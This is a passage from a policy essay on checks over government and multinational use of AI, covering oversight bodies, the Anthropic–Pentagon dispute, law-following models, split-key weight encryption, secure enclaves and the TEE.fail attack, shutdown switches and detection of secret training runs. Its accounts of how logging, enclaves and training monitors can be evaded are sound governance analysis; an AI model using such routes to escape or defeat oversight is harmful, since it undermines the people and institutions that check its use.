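4. Auditors compare the model's logs with those conditions and report a breach.
5. A court orders the agency to stop.

The easiest way for the agency to avoid these overseers is to not ask for their approval. A general-purpose model may need no new training to search bank records. If officials already use one to summarise documents, they can give it the records and type a different question, and a board that approves models would never hear about it. The board would have to approve uses of data instead, and the people who run the databases would have to refuse access unless the board had approved it. An agency might have thousands of uses for one model, so the board would also need to approve harmless ones in bulk and spend its time on those that involve force, arrests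 or citizens' private records.

The board's members must also be able to reject requests safely. If the president can dismiss them, he can replace anyone who does. Congress could give them fixed terms, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly sided with presidents who wanted to dismiss officials with such protection. In a coalition, no president could dismiss members appointed by other governments.

A different actor holds each of the main checks, and some checks restrain only companies. Those would help little in this example, where the government itself wants the surveillance.

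| Check | Who holds it | What triggers it | If someone defies it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Budgets and reports** | Congress | The yearly budget, or a report that a law requires | Congress can cut funds, hold hearings or impeach | Government |
| **Court orders** | Judges | A lawsuit or a request for a warrant | Judges can fine or jail people, if officials carry out the order | Government and companies |
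| **Inspectors general** | Watchdogs inside agencies | A complaint or their own suspicion | They tell Congress but can't stop anything | Government |
| **Outside auditors** | Firms that a company hires | An agreed schedule | They tell the company's board, or resign | Companies, under the present accord |
| **Several suppliers** | The agency that buys AI | A supplier that fails or refuses | The agency buys elsewhere | Companies |
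| **Contract limits** | The supplier | A breach that it finds out about | It can sue or stop supplying | Any customer that signs, including a government |
| **A law-following model spec** | Whoever trains the model | An unlawful instruction | The model refuses, unless someone retrains or replaces it | Anyone who uses the model |

### How a secret programme escaped its overseers

In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls, but not what was said on them. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. It let analysts search the records only for numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism.

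In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule daily. The agency's computers were checking new records against about 17,800 numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which met the standard. For several months afterward, one of the judges made the agency ask the court before each search. But the court had no auditors of its own, so it didn't learn of the violations for almost three years, until the government reported them.

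Members of the intelligence committees in Congress knew about the programme but couldn't discuss it in public. Ordinary people had little chance of winning in court, because they couldn't prove that the NSA had collected their records. This changed in June 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked one of the secret court orders to the press. An appeals court ruled in May 2015 that Congress had never authorised the collection, and Congress voted the next month to end it.

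Congress also has less control over spending on secret programmes. In 2003 it stopped funding Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme to search financial, travel and other records for terrorists. But Congress let some of the work continue for foreign intelligence under a classified annex, and reporters later found parts of the programme at the NSA under other names.

Inspectors general can read classified records and question staff. But the defence secretary can block some investigations by his department's inspector general to protect national security, though he must tell Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but she didn't reinstate them.

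Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that these checks are already weak, because legislatures often lack the access and capacity to supervise military and intelligence work. AI could weaken them further by replacing officials who might refuse an order. But it could also make supervision easier, because AI agents write down much of their reasoning and create records automatically, and other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour. The article proposes that agencies log all their use of AI, keep the logs as federal records and have software report suspicious cases to an outside body, such as a surveillance court or a congressional committee.

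A system like this might have alerted the court to the NSA's 16,000 improper numbers within days. It would work only if someone outside the agency held the logs, since officials with something to hide could otherwise delete them. They could also run the model on a machine that keeps no logs. Forethought therefore wants national security whistleblowers to be free to talk to Congress, and wants the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditors, to have more capacity to examine AI used in national security.

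### What Anthropic's contract could and couldn't stop

Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons were promises in a contract. The company could do very little to enforce them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It couldn't see what officials typed into Claude, and it couldn't change or switch off a model it had delivered. The government's version of Claude gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring system can't block anything. If the Pentagon had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a leak.

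The Pentagon still wanted the limits removed. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI. When he met Anthropic on 24 February, he called its concerns "understandable" but said that he had many other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Buying from several suppliers protects an agency from one that fails or cheats, and here it also protected the Pentagon from one that refused its terms. OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

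Besides changing suppliers, Hegseth announced on 27 February that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The law he later cited in support limits the defence secretary's power to act alone. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary has to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure would do, and explain his reasons to committees of Congress. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence.

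None of this slowed him down. Emil Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the four-page risk assessment in place of the intelligence chief and dated it one business day after Hegseth's announcement. The letters to Congress described no less intrusive measures, and Congress didn't ask about them. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

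The California court was a better check. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and struck them down in August. The government had argued that its procedural errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin disagreed, reasoning that he might have changed his mind if he had known more.

The majority in Washington excused similar shortcuts because a proper process would not have changed the decision, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises the company's petition. If judges excuse a skipped check whenever an official has already decided, the check least constrains the most determined officials. Judges are even more cautious during a war. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it didn't want to manage the Pentagon's choice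 of AI suppliers during a conflict, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

The two courts also applied different laws. The one Lin applied concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The majority in Washington read theirs more broadly, so that it depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

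Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

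For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but Lin's judgment prevents the wider boycott. Both cases are about how the government may treat a supplier. They don't settle whether the government may conduct the surveillance that Anthropic refused to support. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon may buy AI from any supplier it likes.

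Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute calls such limits "a private veto over lawful operations". Nobody elected Amodei, and Michael says Anthropic once proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which would work poorly in the middle of a battle. But the limits were hardly a veto, because they rested on a promise that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

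Thayer's argument also depends on the law already setting sensible limits. Amodei complained that it doesn't, because legislators wrote surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. American police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar data from brokers without one. Before AI, reading all of it would have taken too many people. Forethought wants Congress to close this loophole. Until it does, "any lawful use" may include a good deal of mass surveillance.

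### Rules aimed at companies

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight in the accord that Trump and six companies signed on 29 September. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, a separate internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check again. A committee of independent directors should receive all their reports and make sure that problems get fixed.

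At the meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA. They also promised to have minimum standards in place by 31 January, and said they would "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

This divides authority only within the company, which hires the auditor and might choose a more agreeable one next year. If an auditor warns that a model breaks into other people's computers, the directors can release it anyway, and the accord gives no official the power to stop them. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal duties. A company that falsely claimed to follow it might still face a case under older laws for deceiving its customers or investors.

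Financial auditing has had similar problems. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and it approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect and punish the auditors of listed companies. The accord creates no comparable board for AI.

It also deals mainly with hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act in unintended ways. A model that searched citizens' bank records for a security agency would be doing what its user intended, so it could pass every audit.

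Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, test the models, and require a company to withdraw one from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can impose fines of up to 7 per cent or €35 million, again whichever is higher, for practices that the act bans outright, such as some kinds of social scoring.

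The act also lets police use live facial recognition in public places only for a few permitted reasons, such as searching for a kidnapped child, and only with approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop at once and delete the results. A deployment board for a national AI project could copy this rule, since it allows quick action without letting an emergency last indefinitely.

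But the act doesn't apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs it. The official reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. A government could therefore avoid the act's approval requirement for live facial recognition in policing by classifying surveillance of its citizens as national security work. Each state also decides whether its own public bodies can be fined under the act.

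Other European law covers some of this gap. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the right to privacy, partly because a minister rather than an independent body approved the warrants. The applicants filed their first complaint in 2013, after Snowden's leaks, so the ruling took about eight years.

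### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Auditors and judges usually review an action after it has happened, but a person who refuses an order can stop it beforehand. In 2024 several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, which Forethought thinks probably prevented something worse. *Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents that take over such work, in government and other high-stakes settings, should be trained to refuse orders that break a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The agents would be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. Without this training, they could become "AI henchmen" that commit crimes for their owners.

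O'Keefe and colleagues think that because current models can read laws and reason about them in ordinary language, programmers no longer need to translate each law into computer code, the approach earlier scholars imagined. They also want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, as it already does on companies.

In the surveillance example, such a model might refuse to search for a named person without a warrant, but it would search data that agencies can legally buy from brokers. It enforces the law as it stands, so it can't replace the limits that Anthropic wanted unless Congress enacts them.

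Even a small error rate could make the refusals useless. Suppose an agency's AI receives ten million instructions a year, and 100 of them are illegal. A model that classified 99 per cent of cases correctly would refuse 99 of the 100, but also about 100,000 legal ones. Only about one refusal in a thousand would be right, and officials would soon learn to override them all. If the model wrongly refused only one legal instruction in 100,000, about half its refusals would be right.

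A model could come closer to the second figure if it refused only flagrant crimes and sent doubtful cases to a human lawyer or judge. Forethought suggests that government AI should at least not help undermine the constitutional order, though it concedes that even this is hard to assess.

The model also needs a rule for whose reading of the law to follow. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department secretly advised that the CIA could legally waterboard a prisoner, and the department later withdrew their main opinion on torture. A model trained to treat the government's own lawyers as the final authority would have accepted that advice. A model that relied only on its own judgement might obstruct an elected government over an honest disagreement. It would be safer for the model to follow court rulings and refer new questions to a judge with access to classified information, but this would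 require a court that could answer within hours.

The September ruling in Washington makes it riskier for companies to train models to refuse unlawful orders, because the judges counted Claude's trained-in restrictions against Anthropic regardless of its motives. By that reasoning, the Pentagon could arguably blacklist a company whose model refused such orders if the two disagreed about what was unlawful. Congress could remove this risk by requiring government AI to follow the law, which would make refusal a public rule instead of one company's policy. An executive order already requires AI in government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, but any president could revoke it.

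A government that held the weights could still retrain the model in secret. A law can make this a crime, but preventing it takes technical controls.

### Writing the rules before a crisis

Many of the laws that could limit deployment don't exist yet. According to Forethought, only a Pentagon directive governs American autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could rescind it at any time. No specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the armed forces. Forethought suggests adding rules to the yearly defence and intelligence bills, because Congress has to pass those. The rules could require several people to authorise an attack, or require software that keeps weapons from operating in certain places.

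Congress could also limit how much autonomous force one person may command. If an army had 100,000 armed robots and nobody could command more than 1,000, a plotter who wanted all of them would need at least 100 commanders. This would restore some of the need for cooperation that automation removes. But if 5,000 robots were enough to seize the capital, five commanders could do it, so the limit would have to be much lower for units stationed nearby.

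Forethought also wants somebody to design a government AI project in advance, so a good plan is ready if a crisis comes. The design would give several groups seats on the governing board, let overseers work with classified material, and require outside audits. The project would end on a fixed date unless the government renewed it, and no single company could control all the technology the project depended on.

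Such safeguards might slow the government's use of AI, and Forethought accepts that protecting a democracy from its own leaders does little good if the democracy then loses to a foreign rival. This is a reason to start with logs and audits, which cause little delay, and to require prior approval only where a mistake or abuse would be hard to reverse.

Researchers also have some influence while AI companies still need them. Forethought suggests that they pledge, as individuals, not to work on certain uses of AI, which would avoid the antitrust problem that companies face when they agree on limits. A government project would struggle today if hundreds of leading researchers refused to join. Their refusal would matter much less once AI could do their research.

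## Technical controls held jointly by several parties

Laws, contracts and votes restrain a government only if enough people act on them. The members of a coalition could also build limits into the machines, so that a model won't run unless several countries take part. These controls should work even if a member breaks the agreement, for example if the United States took over the project's data centres after AGI arrived.

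### Splitting the key

A model's weights are a file, which the project can encrypt so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a long number, and the members could split it so that no single member knows it. Forethought suggests doing this with Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method.

Suppose the key is 5. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random number, say 3, and uses the rule 5 + 3x modulo 7, where "modulo 7" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7. For x = 1 the rule gives 8, which leaves 1. For x = 2 it gives 11, which leaves 4, and for x = 3 it gives 14, which leaves 0. Three countries each get one of these remainders as their share.

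Any two countries can recover the key. For the first two, the result rises by 3, from 1 to 4, when x rises from 1 to 2. The key is the result at x = 0, so it must be 1 − 3 = −2, which is the same as 5 modulo 7. One country alone learns nothing about the key. If its share is 1, the key could be 0 (with 1 as the random number), 1 (with 0), 2 (with 6), or any of the other four possibilities. All seven are equally likely, so a faster computer would not help it guess.

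To require six countries out of nine, the rule needs terms up to x⁵, because it takes six points to determine such a curve. A real key would also be much longer, often nearly 80 digits.

Forethought would apply its six-of-nine rule to unlocking the weights, so the United States could not unlock them alone or even with four allies. Six other founders could unlock them without the United States, which is absent from 28 of the 84 possible groups of six.

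The United States might find this harder to accept than the voting rules, which let it block major decisions. The members could give it a veto here too, for example by giving it four shares and the other eight founders one each, and requiring nine to unlock the model. The United States would then need five of the other founders, and all eight together would be one share short without it. But if the United States destroyed its four shares, nobody could ever open the model again.

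A key is useless without the encrypted file and enough chips to run the model, so the allies would need both outside the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), on how countries could cope with losing access to foreign AI, concludes that having the weights is necessary but not sufficient. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a different approach, in which a joint project securely sends the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member country. No member could then cut off the others, but each could use the model alone.

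The members would also have to lock the weights early, because a host could copy them during training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which the chips encrypt the weights during training and several parties may have to approve their release. According to the paper, this would not prevent misuse in places where the model was allowed to run.

### Running a model without trusting its host

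The main weakness of split keys is that a computer normally needs the unlocked weights to run the model. If six founders send their shares to an American data centre, whoever controls the machines there may be able to copy the weights. The copy needs no key, so the allies could not disable it by withdrawing their shares afterwards. A model with a trillion weights of two bytes each fills two terabytes, which a connection carrying ten gigabits a second could move in under half an hour.

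In theory, the founders never have to unlock the weights, because they can calculate with their shares. Suppose a second secret is 1 and its rule is 1 + 2x modulo 7, which gives the shares 3, 5 and 0. If each country adds its two shares modulo 7, the results are 4, 2 and 0. Those are shares of 6, the sum of the two secrets, though no country has seen either secret. Multiplying is harder, because the countries have to exchange messages during the calculation. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) explains that some other steps in today's language models are notoriously demanding to calculate this way.

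*From Models to Services* (2026) reports that a three-party system took about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-weight model. At that speed, a 400-token answer would take about 33 hours. The test also assumed that all three parties followed the rules, which a coalition could not safely assume of a member that had already broken an agreement.

Another method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets a single computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a study of ways to hide users' questions, estimates that this makes large language models run 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computing does. An answer that now takes one second would take about 3 to 28 hours.

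### What secure hardware can and can't do

Secure hardware is more practical, because the chips calculate with ordinary unlocked weights. It keeps them in a sealed part of the machine, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's main operating system can't read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's version protects weights in the processor, in the AI chips' memory and on the links between them. Combined with split keys, it could work like this:

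1. The machine starts, and its hardware produces a signed report of the software it has loaded.
2. Each founder compares the report with the software that all of them have approved.
3. Founders who are satisfied send their shares over an encrypted connection.
4. The machine rebuilds the key inside the sealed part, unlocks the weights and answers questions without ever giving the weights out.

This could stop a dishonest administrator. In April, Ansari (2026) wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia's secure mode did not yet support several AI chips working together, which large models require. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a system that does support several, though training a leading model can take thousands.

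The protection is much weaker against someone who can open the machine. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that use a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that current processors always scramble the same data at the same memory address in the same way, and that both attacks exploit this. Fixing this weakness requires changing the processor's circuits.

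According to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the TEE.fail attack defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers, takes three minutes and is inexpensive. The attacker must also have compromised the operating system, but a host government would probably control that.

*TEE Anchor* notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. That helps a bank that rents computers from a cloud company, but it would reassure coalition members less, because the guards at an American site would probably work for the Americans. Nvidia didn't design its system for such a case. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the design, lists sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope.

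The signed report also depends on the manufacturer's honesty. Nvidia is an American company, so the US government might order it to vouch for a machine that leaks the weights.

Ansari argues that even a state with specialised laboratories could not realistically alter thousands of chips one by one. This strengthens the case for controls that a cheat would have to defeat on every chip, but a state might need to defeat only one machine to steal a model's weights.

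### Who could seize a data centre, and how fast?

Every data centre is in some country, and that country's police or army can enter it. The government might not need them, because it could order the company that runs the site to hand over control. Troops who had prepared might be inside within minutes. The allies would have to notice, rule out a false alarm and agree on what to do, which could easily take hours. If the weights were already unlocked, someone could have copied them by then.

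Half the project's chips would be outside the United States, which gives them some protection from seizure by the US government. The United States has troops in Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain, but sending them into a data centre there would mean attacking an ally. Spreading out the sites protects the weights less than the chips, because anyone who takes one unlocked copy from any site has the model. Germany could also seize a German site, so every new host is another government that the rest have to trust.

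Shutdown switches are meant to make a seized site useless. The simplest kind shuts the chips down when it receives a signal from abroad, but soldiers could cut the site's cables before anyone sent it. With a better kind, the chips stop unless they receive a fresh permission at regular intervals, so cutting the cables doesn't help. A government that seized the site could use the chips only until the current permission expired, which would take at most a day if permissions lasted a day, but could take a month if they lasted a month. However, the shorter the permission, the more likely a broken cable or a diplomatic quarrel is to stop the project by accident.

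In one design that Ansari describes, 10,000 tiny circuits on each chip would check for permission and disable parts of the chip when that permission expired. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. No working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip firms began now, it would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Even then, a government with stolen weights could run them on older chips without the circuits.

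The founders would also have to decide how many of them must agree to stop the project. If any one of the nine could stop it alone, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown that year would be about 37 per cent. Requiring four founders would cut the chance to below 0.1 per cent, but four governments would then have to agree during an emergency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

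Members may also dislike buying chips that others can turn off. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the researcher Lennart Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using such chips.

The variant in which each founder can disable only its own chips avoids this problem. It also needs no new technology if each founder keeps its chips on its own territory, where it can cut the power to them. But suppose the project has two million chips, half of them in the United States, and one copy of the finished model runs on 100. If the allies destroyed every chip outside the United States, the Americans could still run 10,000 copies, though they would have only half the project's original capacity to train a successor.

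### Could a member train a model in secret?

A member could evade all these controls by training its own model. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) argues that an international monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than a treaty limiting what each country developed. Members who run a project together can watch it from the inside, so they mainly need to check that nobody trains elsewhere.

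The parties could begin by counting chips. New chips are fairly easy to track because TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and only three firms make the fast memory they need. Existing chips are harder to track, but *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

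Forethought's draft treaty requires permission to train a model with more than 10^27 operations. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that. The table uses those assumptions to show how long a secret site would need to reach the limit. It also gives Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions about finding such a site.

| H100 chips at the site | Time to reach the limit | Could others find it? |
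|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 years | It would be hard |
| 10,000 | 8 years | Mostly, if nobody hides it |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months | Probably, but not certainly if somebody hides it |

Satellite images can reveal a site of 10,000 chips because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site of 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 chips, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure of 10,000 is based on this one public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

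A training limit of 10^27 operations looks roughly enforceable today, but it may not stay useful. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take a ninth of that in two years. A site with 10,000 chips could then train it in under 11 months. The members would have to lower the limit and then look for smaller sites.

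They could also check where registered chips are by sending each one a coded question from a server and timing the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that this would take several dozen servers and less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) includes location checks among the methods that governments could introduce in about a year.

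A party that wants to cheat might spread its training over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that this takes more chips in total, and that the authorities would notice if a large number of registered chips stopped reporting. But the party could meet some of its need with older, unregistered chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could count the chips at known data centres by their unique identifiers and compare the count with the site's electricity use. If a site declared 10,000 H100s, which should draw about 10 megawatts, but its meter read 12 megawatts, it might have 2,000 undeclared chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would add tamper-proof cameras and continuous checks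 on site.

Telling what the declared chips are doing is harder. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperated, but found no systematic tests against operators trying to disguise it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) has since claimed the best results so far at robust monitoring.

Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around monitoring devices and chip security features until research advances substantially. Whistleblowers and interviews with staff could help sooner, but their usefulness depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. A project that used AI systems as researchers would have fewer people to interview.

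A member could also cheat with much less hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a member might develop better algorithms in a small secret data centre, then use them in a training run at a monitored one. Running a finished model in secret would be even easier, and Ansari found no comprehensive plan for monitoring that.

*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if members stopped trusting the monitoring, they could demand to see everything the chips were doing. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they were off. This would be much more convincing, but members would lose the economic benefits of running AI.

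### Which controls would stop a member that used force?

The table applies one test to each control: whether it would stop a member that was willing to use force on its own soil.

| Control | What happens when the member seizes its own sites | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|
| **Split key, weights locked** | It can't unlock them without five other founders | Yes |
| **Calculating with shares** | It gets only the shares held there | No, far too slow |
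| **Secure hardware** | It can open the machines and may extract the weights | Partly |
| **Shutdown by signal** | It can cut the cables first | Yes |
| **Chips that need permission** | The project's chips soon stop, but older chips still work | No |
| **Data centres abroad** | It loses those chips and keeps its own | Yes |
| **Counts and inspections** | It can expel the inspectors, which warns the others | Partly |

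With today's technology, only the split key would stop such a member from using the model, and only while the weights stayed locked. The allies could insist on unlocking the strongest models only outside the United States. But American data centres, with half the project's compute, could then neither run nor train those models, because both require usable weights. They would be left with minor work, and Washington would have little reason to join. The allies would probably have to let the United States hold usable weights. They would then rely on the United States continuing to need things they could withhold, such as chipmaking machines.

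## How rivals left outside would respond

An American project would exclude China, and so would a coalition of democracies, at least until China accepted an invitation to buy in. China could respond by racing to build its own AGI, stealing the project's weights or sabotaging its data centres. It might also join a project whose terms it could accept. The founders can influence which of these China does.

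### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study how competition affects safety. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

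A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 0.1, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping a few precautions, but if µ is 10, dropping all of them will rarely change who wins.

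Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than a win by an equally careful rival, so the cut raises its expected payoff by εse/µ. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

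Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability** | 0% | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| **Its own** | 19% | 44% | 33% | 67% |
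| **Everyone's** | 23% | 45% | 42% | 67% |

The race is safer with fewer teams and less enmity between them. More surprisingly, it is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

Adding teams occasionally makes the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 2.1 per cent for two teams but 0.5 per cent for five.

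The model assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it goes slowly enough, which nobody knows to be true. It also leaves out theft, sabotage and the misuse of an AI that works.

### Would a merger calm the race?

Suppose five American companies and one Chinese project are racing, with µ at 2 and enmity at 0.5, and each knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is 51 per cent. If the American companies merge, two teams remain and the chance falls to 19 per cent.

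But the two remaining teams might be much more hostile to each other than the American companies were. If enmity rises to 1, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent, which is still an improvement. If skill matters more (µ = 4), the same merger slightly raises the chance of disaster, from 6.4 to 8.3 per cent. The model therefore gives some support for merging companies, provided the merger doesn't greatly increase hostility with China.

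A coalition would do little to reduce the number of teams competing to build AGI, because America's allies have few serious projects to give up. Only a project that included China could reduce the number to one. A coalition without China would still face one Chinese rival, so it would help only if it reduced the enmity between them. China might fear a project restrained by several governments less than one controlled by the American president. But it might see a coalition of nine countries that refused to sell it chips as an attempt to encircle it.

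In the model, a leader with a larger lead also takes more precautions. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by its enmity (e) toward its rival, up to a maximum of 1. At complete enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and one that is 1 ahead takes every precaution.

Davidson and Hadshar make a similar point in Forethought's note on merging the western projects. If pooling chips sped up American work, it could reduce racing, because the United States could afford to go slowly later. But they list several reasons why the lead might not grow:

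- China might merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently.
- A single American project could be more bureaucratic and have fewer new ideas.
- China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

Even with a longer lead, the United States might not pause. A president who had persuaded Congress to fund the project in order to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause while China was catching up. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a merger would intensify the race with China without making the United States much more likely to win it.

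They are also unsure whether a merger would make theft less likely. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government would probably give it the best protection available. But it would attract more serious attempts, and attract them earlier, before its defences were ready. Suppose thieves make one attempt on the leading company's weights, with a 20 per cent chance of success. If a merger halved the chance of success for each attempt but led to three attempts, the overall risk would rise to 27 per cent. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to protect.

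Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to succeed and would have an even stronger reason to try after a merger. A theft could undo most of what the merger was meant to achieve. If China stole a month-old copy of the best model, it would be about a month behind on models, however long the American lead had been. A coalition would face the same risk of theft in more places, since it would keep half its chips outside the United States.

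### Is China racing?

The security case for a national project assumes that China is racing to AGI or soon will be. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt this. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither Chinese rhetoric nor public evidence on investment supported the assumption. They add that many leading models have public weights, which would be odd in a real race. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) still think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

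This evidence doesn't rule out a secret programme, and China could change its policy. But an American project to beat China might itself start a race between the two countries.

Whether racing makes sense also depends on what each side expects to gain. On the usual view, racing is best whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with two states that each get a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one AI companies face.

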